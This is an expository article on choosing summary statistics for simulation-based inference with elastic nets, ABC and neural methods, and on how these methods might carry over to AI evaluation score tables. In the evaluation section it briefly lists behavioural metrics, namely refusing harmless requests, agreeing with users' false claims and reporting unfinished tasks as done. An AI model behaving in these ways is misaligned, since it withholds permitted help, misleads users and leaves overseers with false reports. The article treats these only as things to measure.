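# Selecting summary statistics of AI behaviour by regularised regression

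## Summary statistics in simulation and in AI evaluation

A summary statistic is a number, such as a mean, a rate or a test score, that is computed from raw output and used in its place. Researchers need these statistics when a process produces more output than a person can compare directly. A simulated epidemic, for example, yields a case count for every city on every day, and an AI model under evaluation yields thousands of answers. Researchers reduce this output to a few statistics, and conclusions based only on those statistics cannot account for the information they omit.

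Regularised regression can automate part of the choice of summary statistics. An analyst proposes many candidate statistics and fits a regression that predicts a quantity of interest from them, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Statistics that contribute little to the prediction get small weights or drop out. People who fit simulation models to data developed this method. Evaluators of AI models face a similar choice and usually make it by hand.

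A simulation's output can have far more dimensions than the model has parameters. Shalizi (2021), in *A Note on Simulation-Based Inference by Matching Random Features*, gives the example of an epidemic model with three parameters whose data, daily series from several cities over some months, have 630 dimensions. The distributions this model can produce all fit into a three-dimensional space, so in principle a handful of numbers should be enough to tell one parameter setting from another, but it is hard to know which numbers to use.

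### Indirect inference

A simulator is a program that turns parameters, written θ, into artificial data. Statisticians would normally estimate θ by maximising the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ, but nobody can calculate that probability for a complicated simulator. In *Indirect Inference*, Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault (1993) found a way to estimate θ that requires only the ability to run the simulator. The economist Anthony Smith published a closely related method in the same journal that year.

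Their method uses a second model, the auxiliary model, whose coefficients serve as summary statistics. This model is quick to fit but may be wrong. Fitting it to data does not by itself give a trustworthy estimate of θ, which is why Gourieroux and colleagues call its criterion "incorrect".

1. Fit the auxiliary model to the real data and record its coefficients, b̂.
2. Choose a value of θ, run the simulator several times at that value, fit the same auxiliary model to each artificial data set, and average the coefficients.
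3. Measure how far this average lies from b̂.
4. Repeat for other values of θ and keep the one that comes closest.

As the number of simulations in step 2 grows, the average converges to a value that depends only on θ. The binding function, b(θ), maps θ to this value. Drovandi (2018), in *ABC and Indirect Inference*, describes the procedure as a correction for assuming the wrong model, in which the analyst asks which θ could have produced the auxiliary estimate obtained from the real data.

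With more than one coefficient, step 3 needs a rule for combining the gaps, and the usual rule is the quadratic form

(b(θ) − b̂)ᵀ W (b(θ) − b̂),

where W is the weight matrix. If W is the identity matrix, every squared gap counts equally. Ideally W is the inverse of the statistics' variance matrix, so that noisy statistics count for less and two statistics that move together do not count twice. Since that matrix is unknown at the start, Shalizi describes a two-step routine: estimate θ with crude weights, simulate at the estimate to learn how much the statistics vary, then estimate again with better weights. Smith's version of 1993 avoids W altogether by choosing the θ whose simulated coefficients give the real data the highest likelihood under the auxiliary model. The price, according to Drovandi, is some precision in large samples compared with the distance version under an optimal W.

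A wrong auxiliary model can still lead to the right θ under fairly mild conditions. Shalizi's notebook page *Indirect Inference* (2010) gives two sufficient conditions: the auxiliary estimates converge to b(θ) uniformly in θ, and b(θ) is invertible, meaning that no two values of θ share the same statistics. A better auxiliary model makes the estimate of θ more precise. Smith's dictionary entry *Indirect Inference* (2018) notes that in the limiting case where the auxiliary model is correctly specified, indirect inference is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

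### A worked example

Take a moving-average process, in which each observation is a fresh random shock plus a fraction θ of the previous shock:

yₜ = εₜ + θεₜ₋₁, with shocks of variance 1.

Because the shocks are unobserved, θ is awkward to estimate directly. A regression of each observation on the one before it, yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + error, is quick to fit. Although this autoregression is the wrong model for the data, *Indirect Inference for Locally Stationary Models* (Frazier and Koo, 2019) uses it as the auxiliary model for a version of the process in which θ drifts over time.

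With θ constant the binding function has a formula. The variance of y is 1 + θ² and the covariance of neighbouring observations is θ, so the slope ρ settles at θ/(1 + θ²). Some values:

| θ | b(θ), the slope the autoregression settles on |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.275 |
| 0.4 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 0.441 |
| 0.9 | 0.497 |
| 2.0 | 0.400 |

Suppose the real data give a slope of 0.40. The estimate of θ is then 0.5, not 0.40, because simulations at θ = 0.5 produce slopes around 0.40. Simulations at θ = 0.4 produce slopes around 0.345, which is too low, and simulations at θ = 0.6 produce slopes around 0.441, which is too high. In practice the analyst doesn't know these typical slopes in advance and has to estimate them by simulation, which adds a little noise. With H simulations at each θ, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + 1/H, so it increases by 10 percent with ten simulations.

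The table shows two problems that matter beyond this example. The slope is 0.400 at both θ = 0.5 and θ = 2.0, so it identifies θ only if the analyst rules out one of these values beforehand. Frazier and Koo do so by restricting θ to values between −1 and 1. A statistic can also be informative in one range of θ and nearly useless in another, and here the slope barely changes as θ approaches 1. When the true θ is 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the slope shifts the estimate of θ by about 0.02. When the true θ is 0.9, the same error either lowers the estimate to about 0.80 or gives a slope above 0.5, which no θ can produce.

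Ghysels, Khalaf and Vodounou (1994), in *Simulation Based Inference in Moving Average Models*, tested the approach on short series. They used an autoregression with eight lags, 200 observations and 1,000 repetitions, and compared the simulation-based estimate with one from an explicit formula. When the true θ was 0.5, the formula was slightly more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.073 against 0.087. When θ was 0.99, the simulation-based estimate was clearly more accurate, with an error of 0.084 against 0.130.

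### Approximate Bayesian computation

Like indirect inference, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) compares summary statistics from simulated and real data, but it returns a range of plausible values for θ instead of a single estimate. The analyst draws θ at random from a prior distribution, which describes the values that seemed plausible beforehand, then runs the simulation and keeps the draw if its summary statistics fall within a set tolerance of the real ones. The surviving draws approximate the posterior distribution, which describes what is plausible after seeing the data. In *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018) estimate the rate at which impurities occur in steel from a single statistic, the 112 impurities visible in one slice. When they required exactly 112 in the simulated slice, about 25,000 of 5 million draws survived, or 0.5 percent.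 Accepting any count within 10 of 112 kept 10.5 percent of draws, and within 20 kept 20.5 percent, but the resulting distributions were too wide. A looser tolerance therefore saves computing time but makes the approximation less accurate.

### Too few statistics and too many

With too few statistics, different values of θ can give the same summary. *Improving the Accuracy of Marginal Approximations in Likelihood-Free Inference via Localisation* (2022) shows this for the moving-average process with one more lag, which has coefficients θ₁ and θ₂. If the process is summarised by its variance and the covariance of neighbouring observations, matching both statistics can leave two solutions. The pairs (0.6, 0.5) and (0.758, 0.187) both give a variance of 1.61 and a covariance of 0.90, to within rounding. Collecting more data or changing W will not separate them. Adding the covariance of observations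 two steps apart will, because it equals θ₂.

Adding a statistic helps only if it provides new information. *On Consistency of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) works through the same kind of process with a third statistic that repeats information in the others, and the ambiguity remains. When no available statistic can resolve the ambiguity, it is reasonable to report the whole set of values that fit equally well. Econometricians are still extending indirect inference to such cases, as in *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026).

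Each extra statistic adds its own random variation to the distance, which is a reason not to include everything. Prangle (2015), in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, explains that with many statistics almost no simulation matches on all of them, so the analyst has to loosen the tolerance and accept poor matches. He also reports a theoretical result that, under optimal tuning, the mean squared error of an ABC estimate falls in proportion to n^(−4/(q+4)), where n is the number of simulations and q the number of statistics. Cutting that error tenfold takes 100 times as many simulations with four statistics, and a million times as many with twenty. The result strictly holds only for very large n and small tolerances, but it gives a fair idea of how quickly the number of simulations needed grows as statistics are added.

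Carrella, Bailey and Madsen (2020), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models with Linear Regressions*, generated ten statistics, each equal to its index (0 to 9) times θ plus noise of variance 1, and recovered θ by ABC with an average error of 0.083. When they replaced the first five statistics with pure noise, the error rose by more than half, to 0.129. The replacement removed little information about θ, because those five had the smallest multipliers. It raises the lowest error that an unbiased estimate could achieve by only about 6 percent.

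A good W should protect against this, but in the same experiment the standard choice made matters worse. Carrella and colleagues weighted each statistic by the inverse of its variance across all their simulations. A statistic that responds to θ varies much more across simulations with different θ than pure noise does, so the useless statistics got the largest weights. In their set-up, the most informative of the ten statistics has a variance of 28, so it gets one twenty-eighth of the weight of a noise statistic. The ideal W uses the variance at a fixed θ, which here is the same for all ten.

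Drovandi cites Heggland and Frigessi's (2004) rule that a summary statistic should be sensitive to changes in θ and stable across repeated simulations at the same θ. Checking statistics by hand is slow, and an analyst whose first set fails has to start again. Shalizi proposes to skip this selection and match 2d + 1 random functions of the data for a model with d parameters, so the epidemic model, with three parameters, would need seven. He gives early numerical evidence and describes the note as preliminary. Carrella and colleagues replace the distance search with a regression that selects and weights the statistics automatically.

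### An AI evaluation as a table of scores

An AI evaluation uses a set of items, each a single question or task. Most AI models generate their answers partly at random, so an evaluator may give a model the same item several times. Each attempt is called a run. A person, a program or another AI model grades the runs, and the model's score on the item is the share that succeed. For tasks that take many steps, the model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and retries. The score then describes the model and scaffold together. Even one such run can be expensive.

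A score matrix is a table of scores with one row per AI model and one column per item, or per benchmark (a fixed collection of items with a common scoring rule). With 40 models, 400 items and five runs per item, the matrix reduces 80,000 graded runs to 16,000 numbers. That is still far too many to read, so evaluators summarise again. For capability, they usually average over items.

Behaviour has no default summary statistics. An evaluator who wants to describe how a model tends to act builds a behavioural profile, a short set of numbers meant to hold across many situations. It might include how often the model refuses harmless requests, agrees with a user's false claim, or reports finishing a task it left undone. These are hand-picked metrics, which somebody judged important before fitting anything. Most of the evidence on automatic selection for AI models concerns capability scores, and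 there is little on traits like these.

AI evaluation has both of the modeller's difficulties. Two models that each refuse 5 percent of requests may refuse entirely different ones, and the overall rate can't show this, much as the variance and one covariance failed to distinguish two moving-average processes. Scoring each item separately reveals the difference but adds noise. If a model succeeds on an item half the time, its score from five runs has a standard error of 0.22, so two identical models will often appear to differ by 0.2 or more on that item. Averaging over 400 items reduces the noise from repeated runs to about 0.01.

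### What carries over from simulators, and what does not

The two problems line up closely enough for the methods of one to be worth trying on the other.

| Fitting a simulator | Evaluating AI models |
|---|---|
| Parameter θ | Target: a full benchmark score or a known trait of the model |
| One simulated data set | All the graded runs of one AI model |
| Auxiliary coefficient or other statistic | Item score, benchmark score or behavioural rate |
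| Binding function, from θ to the expected statistics | The relation between a model's trait and its expected scores |
| Simulations at many values of θ | Reference models, which evaluators have tested in full |

The analogy does not hold for the last row. A modeller can run the simulator at any θ, as often as the budget allows. Carrella and colleagues ran theirs 1,000 times for the example with the line, spreading θ evenly from 0 to 2. In *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) criticise established ways of fitting economic simulators because they often need many hundreds of thousands of runs. Unless evaluators train AI models for the purpose, they have to use those that already exist, and only some of those have complete results.

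Relying on existing models limits an evaluator's data in more ways than the number of rows. Existing models come in families that share training data and methods, so forty rows may carry much less information than forty independent draws. Their traits are also correlated. If the more capable models in the sample also refuse less, regression cannot show which of the two traits a statistic responds to, whereas a modeller running a simulation can vary one parameter and hold the other fixed. The modeller also knows each θ exactly because they set it, while an evaluator has to measure the target, with error, before fitting the regression.

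Repeated runs of the same model do not fill the gap, because they add no new value of the target. A hundred more runs make the model's row more precise, as a hundred more simulations at one θ would.

### Testing a prediction

With few rows and many columns, the main danger is overfitting, where the regression fits chance patterns that do not hold in new data. Suppose an evaluator has 20 reference models and 1,000 candidate statistics, all pure noise. Each statistic has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of correlating with the target at 0.68 or beyond, in either direction, so the evaluator should expect to find about one that does. That statistic alone would appear to explain at least 46 percent of the variation in the target. An ordinary regression on 19 of the statistics would fit all 20 models perfectly.

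The remedy is to test predictions on held-out data, meaning cases not used in the fitting. When there are too few cases to set some aside permanently, analysts use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, fit on all parts but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until they have predicted every part. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single case. With 20 models, this means 20 fits, each on 19 models and each used to predict the model left out.

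The evaluator has to choose the statistics afresh within each of those fits. If the evaluator uses all 20 models to find the noise statistic with the 0.68 correlation before leaving any out, each omitted model has already influenced the choice, and the test result will look far too good. Carrella and colleagues require a similar separation when they use simulations to choose between rival models, with any parameters estimated on separate data or in an inner loop of the cross-validation. Near-copies cause a subtler version of the problem, because leaving out one AI model is a weak test if a near-copy of it stays in.

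Two measures recur in reports of such tests. R², also called predictivity, is the share of variation in the target that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean. On held-out data it can fall below 0. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, regardless of the size of the errors, and ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for full agreement. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

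Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and their predicted scores are 55, 58, 74, 72 and 88. The squared errors add up to 113 and the squared deviations from the mean to 1,000, so R² is 0.89. The predictions swap the third and fourth models, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9 and a Kendall correlation of 0.8. If every prediction were instead 20 points too low, the order would be perfect and both rank correlations would equal 1, but R² would be −1, which is worse than predicting the mean for every model. This second set of predictions would be ideal for a league table but dangerous for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

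R² also depends on how much scores vary between models. A typical error of 5 points gives an R² of 0.94 if the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but an R² of 0 if the standard deviation is 5. A method can therefore have a high R² on a sample that ranges from weak to strong models and still fail to distinguish between the strong ones.

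## Estimating a parameter by regressing it on summary statistics

Indirect inference and ABC both run a simulator and search for the θ whose output resembles the data. To use regression instead, the analyst runs the simulator at many known values of θ, computes statistics from each run, and fits an equation that predicts θ from the statistics. *Indirect inference through prediction* (Carrella, Bailey and Madsen, 2018) describes this as turning indirect inference from a minimisation into a prediction. An older result from the ABC literature explains why a prediction of θ also makes a good summary statistic.

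### The posterior mean as a summary statistic

Suppose an analyst draws θ from a prior and simulates data y at each draw. Any rule g(y) for predicting θ has an average squared error that splits into two parts:

E[(θ − g(y))²] = E[(θ − E(θ|y))²] + E[(E(θ|y) − g(y))²].

Here E(θ|y) is the posterior mean, the average of the possible values of θ weighted by how plausible each one is given y. The first part is uncertainty that no rule can remove. The second part is zero only when g(y) equals the posterior mean. A least-squares regression on simulated pairs therefore approximates the posterior mean as closely as the form of the equation and the number of simulations allow.

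Fearnhead and Prangle (2010) proved in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation* that using the parameters' posterior means as summary statistics minimises the expected error of ABC's estimates as the tolerance shrinks to zero. They measured the error of an estimate θ̂ by (θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂), where the matrix A sets how much each parameter matters. The result holds for any A, and the minimum expected error is trace(AΣ), where Σ is the posterior variance matrix given the full data. Point estimates therefore need only one statistic per parameter, so the epidemic model with three parameters would need three statistics in place of its 630 data values. Other sets of statistics can reach the same minimum, but larger sets make ABC noisier.

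The proof covers point estimates under squared error. Under absolute error the best summary would be the posterior median, and neither summary guarantees that the whole posterior distribution is accurate. The posterior mean can even be a value that the data rule out, although it minimises expected squared error. In the moving-average process, a slope of 0.40 fits both θ = 0.5 and θ = 2.0. If the two are equally plausible, the posterior mean is 1.25, but simulations at 1.25 give slopes around 0.49.

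Since nobody can calculate the posterior mean for a complicated simulator, Fearnhead and Prangle estimate it by regression. They call the procedure semi-automatic ABC:

1. Run a rough ABC with arbitrary statistics to find the region where θ plausibly lies. This pilot run is optional if the prior is already narrow.
2. Draw many values of θ from the prior within that region and simulate a data set at each.
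3. For each parameter, regress its simulated values on functions of the simulated data by ordinary least squares. The fitted equation is the summary statistic for that parameter.
4. Run ABC with these statistics, keeping θ within the same region.

The restriction to one region also guards against double solutions such as 0.5 and 2.0, provided that the pilot run excludes one of them. The analyst still chooses which functions of the data enter the regression, so the method is only semi-automatic. In one application, the raw data plus their second, third and fourth powers gave better statistics than other choices. In another, with 10,000 observations per data set, the sorted values and their powers would have made 40,000 predictors, which was too many to fit, so Fearnhead and Prangle used an evenly spaced subset. They also tried the lasso in step 3, but it generally did no better than least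 squares, although they thought it might suit a regression with many predictors.

An analyst who has predicted θ could stop at step 3, but Fearnhead and Prangle give two reasons to go on and run ABC. First, ABC returns a distribution, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. Second, they prove that, as the tolerance shrinks to zero, the posterior mean from ABC is at least as accurate as any other estimate computed from the same statistics, and in their tuberculosis example the direct predictions were sometimes inaccurate. However, a tolerance near zero requires many simulations, and someone with a slow simulator may have only a few hundred.

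### The regression procedure

Carrella and colleagues drop the final ABC run and add a penalty to the regression. For a simulator with K parameters and M candidate statistics, their procedure has four steps.

1. Draw random values for all K parameters and run the simulator. Repeat as often as the budget allows.
2. Compute all M candidate statistics for each run. The result is a table with one row per run, holding the parameters that went in and the statistics that came out.
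3. Fit K separate elastic nets, one per parameter, each with that parameter as the target and all M statistics as predictors.
4. Compute the same M statistics from the real data and insert them into the K fitted equations. The predictions are the parameter estimates.

An elastic net chooses its coefficients β to minimise

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ₁ Σ|βⱼ| + λ₂ Σβⱼ²,

where Y holds the known parameter values and X the statistics. The λ₁ term sets some coefficients to exactly zero and the λ₂ term shrinks the coefficients of statistics that duplicate each other. Cross-validation on the simulated runs determines both λ₁ and λ₂.

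Step 3 replaces three decisions that indirect inference leaves to the analyst: which statistics to use, how to weight them, and how to search for the best θ. The regression directly estimates the inverse of the binding function from the previous section. Before using the real data in step 4, the analyst can test the equation on simulations that weren't used to fit it. A low R² in that test suggests that the statistics don't identify the parameter.

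Carrella and colleagues also list the procedure's weaknesses. Separate regressions can miss dependencies between parameters, and the fitted equation may omit a statistic that the analyst considers important. The method gives a single estimate for each parameter, without a valid confidence interval. It also wastes effort, because the analyst fits an equation for the whole range of θ and then uses it only once.

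### The broken line

The simplest demonstration uses the previous section's example, where S₀ to S₄ are pure noise and only S₅ to S₉ respond to θ. Carrella and colleagues call it the "broken line". They fitted one elastic net to 1,000 runs and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

In this model, the linear rule with the smallest expected squared error gives Sᵢ a weight of i/258 if Sᵢ is informative and 0 if it is not.

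| Statistic | Contribution of θ | Best weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ to S₄ | none | 0 | 0 |
| S₅ | 5θ | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| S₆ | 6θ | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| S₇ | 7θ | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| S₈ | 8θ | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| S₉ | 9θ | 0.035 | 0.027 |

The elastic net dropped all five useless statistics and gave the others weights slightly below the best ones, as expected from a penalty that shrinks coefficients. Its average error on the new runs was 0.058, compared with 0.129 for rejection ABC and 0.133 for a version of ABC that moves through the parameter range step by step. The best weights would give an error of about 0.06, so a better choice of statistics could hardly reduce the regression's error.

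On the straight line, where nine of the ten statistics carry information, the regression's error was 0.053. The switch to noise raised it by only about a tenth, to 0.058, but raised the error of rejection ABC by more than half. The regression was also about 1,100 times faster, though this matters little here because rejection ABC took less than a minute. With a slow simulator, the simulator runs take up nearly all the time.

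### Choosing between models

Sometimes the analyst wants to know which of several models produced the data. The target is then a label instead of a number, so the analyst uses a classifier. The analyst runs every candidate model many times, records the statistics and the model's name for each run, fits a penalised logistic regression that predicts the name from the statistics, and applies it to the statistics of the real data.

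Carrella and colleagues first tried this on the straight and broken lines with θ fixed at 1. Only S₁ to S₄ differ between the two models, since both generate the other six statistics in the same way. After 1,000 runs of each model, the classifier had dropped S₅ to S₉ and given S₀ a coefficient close to zero (0.043). The coefficients of the remaining statistics rose from 0.63 for S₁ to 1.95 for S₄. The broken-line regression for estimating θ had kept nearly the opposite set. An analyst who changes the target therefore has to select again, because whether a set of statistics is good depends on the target.

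A harder test used a simulated fishery in which 100 fishers all follow the same one of ten decision rules. Some rules choose fishing spots at random, some copy successful neighbours, and some mostly return to the best spot found so far. The classifier had to identify the rule from 17 statistics, such as landings, hours at sea and a coarse map of where the boats went. The same rule leads to different behaviour in different waters, so Carrella and colleagues randomly varied three biological quantities across the 10,000 training runs: how many fish each area could hold, how fast the fish spread, and how fast they reproduced. A statistic that depended mainly on the biology then helped little in predicting the rule, and the penalty could drop it.

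On 10,000 new runs, the classifier identified the right rule more often than the usual method, which picks the model whose simulated statistics are closest to the observed ones. It did so even when the usual method was given the correct biological values and the classifier was not. This experiment is the closest in the 2020 paper to a behavioural evaluation, because the target is a disposition and the evaluator sees only its results in a partly unknown environment. The experiment depends on being able to vary the environment freely while holding the rule fixed.

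### The bird population

Most of the evidence on small numbers of runs comes from a simulated bird population with two unknown parameters, the monthly survival rate and the scouting probability (the chance that a subordinate bird leaves to explore a new territory). Earlier researchers had summarised each 20-year simulation with three hand-picked statistics: the average number of birds, its standard deviation, and the average number of empty territories.

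With these three statistics and 125 training runs, Carrella and colleagues estimated the survival rate well, with an R² of 0.979 on 1,000 test runs, but the R² for the scouting probability was only 0.046. Rejection ABC and semi-automatic ABC did no better on the scouting probability, with R² values of −0.065 and −0.100. Part of the problem is the model itself, because the population collapses when few birds scout, and these collapses look much alike.

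They then gave the regression many more candidate statistics. They recorded yearly series for the number of birds, the number of empty territories, and the distributions of the birds' ages and of the months in which groups explored. They summarised each series by its trend, average, last value, standard deviation, range and autoregression coefficients. They reported 127 basic statistics, although multiplying out their description gives 110. Adding all squares and pairwise products brings either total to more than 6,000 candidates. The R² for the scouting probability on 1,000 test runs was as follows.

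| Training runs | Elastic net | Unregularised regression | Semi-automatic ABC | Neural-network ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.467 | −0.488 | cannot be fitted | −0.198 |
| 150 | 0.539 | −0.004 | cannot be fitted | 0.076 |
| 250 | 0.610 | 0.408 | 0.169 | 0.275 |
| 500 | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.447 | 0.222 |
| 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.579 | 0.578 | 0.584 |
| 5,000 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 0.645 | 0.820 |

The hand-picked statistics left out most of the information about scouting. The elastic net could use that information with only 125 runs, or one run for every 50 candidate statistics. With that many runs, the unregularised regression did much worse than guessing the mean.

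Semi-automatic ABC has no result in the first two rows because it uses half the runs for the regression and half for the ABC that follows. With 125 runs, the regression gets about 62. It has more than 100 coefficients, and ordinary least squares cannot determine them from 62 runs because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. With 250 runs, the regression gets 125, which is just enough for 110 statistics and an intercept, and it overfits badly.

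The table overstates the benefit of the penalty alone. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with more than 6,000 predictors and at most 5,000 runs, so the unregularised regression probably used only the basic statistics. Some of the elastic net's lead at 1,000 or 5,000 runs may therefore come from the squares and products, which allow for curved relationships. In practice, the two advantages go together because only a penalised regression can use that many candidate statistics at once.

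Regression also estimated some parameters much better than others in a standard business-cycle model with six parameters. Each run of the model produces five series, such as output and employment, over 150 quarters. Carrella and colleagues built 2,486 candidate summary statistics from correlations and covariances and fitted elastic net regressions on 2,000 runs. On another 2,000 runs, R² was 0.963 for the discount factor (β) and 0.925 for the persistence of technology shocks (φ), but only 0.494 for the depreciation rate (δ) and 0.517 for the curvature of utility (η). It was 0.746 for μ and 0.795 for σ. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, came close to the elastic net on β, φ and σ, with R² of 0.953, 0.882 and 0.730, but its R² on the other three parameters was between −0.007 and 0.072.

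Carrella and colleagues improved the weak estimates of both δ and η by replacing most of the correlations with the coefficients of small auxiliary regressions, as in classical indirect inference. The new pool started from only 48 statistics, but they were varied and worked better than a larger number of similar ones. The choice of candidates matters because a penalised regression can select only from the statistics the analyst supplies.

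### More runs and more flexible methods

In the last row of the bird table, neural-network ABC overtakes the elastic net, by 0.820 to 0.765. Neural-network ABC keeps the simulations closest to the real data, weights them by closeness, and uses a small neural network to correct for the remaining mismatch. It can fit curved relationships and interactions that a linear equation has to approximate with squares and products, but it needs enough simulations to avoid overfitting.

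Carrella and colleagues tested this further on a model of blowfly populations, which is fast enough that they could use 100,000 training runs. It has six parameters and 20 summary statistics. Neural-network ABC had the highest R² for five of the parameters, but its lead over an elastic net with squares and cubes was mostly small, such as 0.944 against 0.935 for the death rate. Its largest lead was 0.473 against 0.413. The elastic net did better on the sixth and hardest parameter, with 0.147 against 0.095, although neither result would be of much use. A penalty has little overfitting to prevent here because there are 5,000 runs for every statistic.

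*No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (2021) argues that results for new estimation methods are hard to generalise because whoever proposes a method also chooses the examples. It reports a much broader test on 41 simulation models, 20 from earlier papers on estimation and 21 agent-based models (simulations of many interacting individuals) from a public library. The models range from toy problems with one summary statistic to an economy with 180. Most had 1,250 or 5,000 runs, and some had up to 200,000.

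The study compared nine algorithms, five based on ABC and four on regression. Each had to recover known parameters from held-out runs. The score works like R² but uses absolute errors instead of squared ones:

performance = 1 − Σ|θ − θ̂| / Σ|θ − θ̄|,

where θ̄ is the average parameter value. Its values are therefore not comparable with the R² values above.

A random forest gave the best estimates in 77 of the 226 estimation problems that at least one algorithm could partly solve, and a generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per statistic, did so in 69. Each of the nine algorithms was best for at least one parameter, and each failed on at least one parameter that another could recover. The best algorithm sometimes differed between parameters of the same agent-based model. Switching from the median algorithm to the best one raised performance by 0.230 on average, whereas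 quadrupling the number of runs raised it by only 0.037. Ten of the 21 agent-based models had at least one parameter that no algorithm could recover.

Elastic nets were not among the nine, because the study required algorithms that produce prediction intervals. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 2020 results, but several entries in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* bear on the reasons behind them:

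- On the broken line, rejection ABC scored 0.810 with 1,250 runs and still 0.810 with 5,000, while ordinary linear regression scored 0.906 and 0.907. More runs did not make up for a distance that includes useless statistics.
- The bird model appears with 2 statistics and with 105. The longer list raised the best score for the scouting probability from 0.067 to 0.587. For the survival rate, which two statistics already identified well, it lowered the score of rejection ABC from 0.851 to 0.731 and raised that of linear regression from 0.755 to 0.870.
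- On the economy with 180 statistics, unregularised linear regression scored below −10 for all eight parameters at 1,250 runs, and below −5 for all eight at 5,000. A random forest scored 0.811 and 0.833 on the easiest of the eight. Since extra runs barely helped, the likely cause is statistics that nearly duplicate each other, which make least-squares coefficients unstable.

The study recommends trying several algorithms on each new model and ranking them by cross-validation. This takes little computation for any method that works from a fixed table of runs. Suppose five algorithms are compared on 500 test cases, with 1,000 simulations allowed per estimate. Five algorithms that search for the best θ would need new simulations for every case, 2.5 million in all, whereas regressions and simple forms of ABC can share the same 1,000.

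The accuracy of a method's point estimates was also a poor guide to the reliability of its intervals. Neural-network ABC had the best point estimates in 33 problems, but in 85 problems its 95 percent intervals contained the true parameter less than 80 percent of the time. Linear regression's intervals contained it at least 80 percent of the time in every problem.

### Neural inference since 2025

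Much current work replaces both the regression and ABC with a neural network. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes neural posterior estimation, in which a network takes simulated output and returns a probability distribution over θ. Once trained, the network can be applied to new data without further simulation. This method doesn't need ABC's tolerance and distance, and it provides the uncertainty estimate that an elastic net lacks. It is less clear whether it removes the need to choose summary statistics.

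Dignum, Choudhary and Lees (2025), in *Simulation-based inference in agent-based models using spatio-temporal summary statistics*, tested this on Schelling's model of residential segregation. Two groups live on a grid, and a household moves if the share of its neighbours who belong to its own group is below a threshold. The task is to recover that threshold from 500, 1,000 or 2,000 runs. Dignum and colleagues used four sets of hand-built statistics: the average share of similar neighbours at the end of the run, the same share at five points in time, the same share for neighbourhoods of five sizes, and all 25 combinations of time and size.

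The single number cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.1 from one of 0.8, because in both cases about half of a household's neighbours are similar. At 0.1 everyone is content with their random starting place, and at 0.8 hardly anyone can be satisfied, so households keep moving at random. The 25 statistics together distinguished the two. Adding only the five times or only the five sizes did not reliably help, and sometimes gave larger errors than the single number.

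Neural methods generally beat rejection ABC in Dignum and colleagues' tests, and they gained more from the richest set of statistics. Neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier to tell real pairs of parameters and statistics from shuffled ones, performed best. But neural posterior estimation got worse with all 25 statistics when the true threshold was between 0.3 and 0.5, and more runs did not fix this. One well-chosen statistic of a new kind might have helped as much as many variations on an existing one. Dignum and colleagues suggest that the total number of moves might have distinguished a threshold of 0.1 from one of 0.8, since only dissatisfied households move.

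Sets of statistics are difficult to compare fairly. *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) points out that a summary may perform better because it distinguishes the data better or because it carries more information in total, and that most experiments cannot separate these explanations. Comparing twenty-five numbers with one is an extreme case of this problem.

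Other recent work uses a network to build the statistics, often in the same way as Fearnhead and Prangle. For example, *Simulation-based inference of yeast centromeres* (2025) trains a deep network to predict θ by minimising squared error, then uses its output as the summary in ABC. Skipping the summary seems to be a mistake. In the experiments of *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026), a network given the raw data performed poorly, and a method with learned summaries did better with 20,000 simulations than that network did with more.

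Learned statistics may not be worth the extra computing, however. *Compressed Simulation-Based Inference* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) develops Shalizi's earlier proposal to use 2d + 1 random functions of the data for a model with d parameters. Each statistic is the cosine of a random combination of neighbouring observations, averaged over time. The paper proves that with this many statistics, the estimated posterior concentrates around the true θ as the data and simulations grow. With 10,000 simulations of each of four time-series models, random statistics matched the better of two learned alternatives and took less computing.

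Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi class learned and random statistics as automatic but not interpretable, and hand-crafted ones as the reverse. Penalised regression falls in between, because the analyst has to propose the candidates but can then read from the fitted equation which of them carry information about θ. Someone who wants only an estimate of θ gains little from this, but an evaluator who wants a short list of tests to keep would run the regression to get that list.

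Neural methods also tend to need many simulations. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) warns that networks trained on few simulations easily overfit, and that common algorithms can produce overconfident results. Two recent methods try to reduce the cost:

- Krouglova, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators*, train a network on a cheap, rough version of the simulator before refining it on the expensive one.
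- Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, learn eight summary statistics by regressing the parameters on simulated series. They then train a second network to generate artificial values of those statistics for any θ. On a model of asset prices, this cut the number of real simulations by 90 percent and still came closer to the correct posterior than standard neural estimation. The gain depended on the mix of real and artificial data.

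Neither Dignum and colleagues nor Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi included a penalised linear regression in their comparisons. The evidence for using one when few runs are available therefore still comes mainly from the bird population, where it was the only method with a useful result at 125 runs. Even 125 is a lot for AI evaluation, where each row of the table requires another fully tested model.

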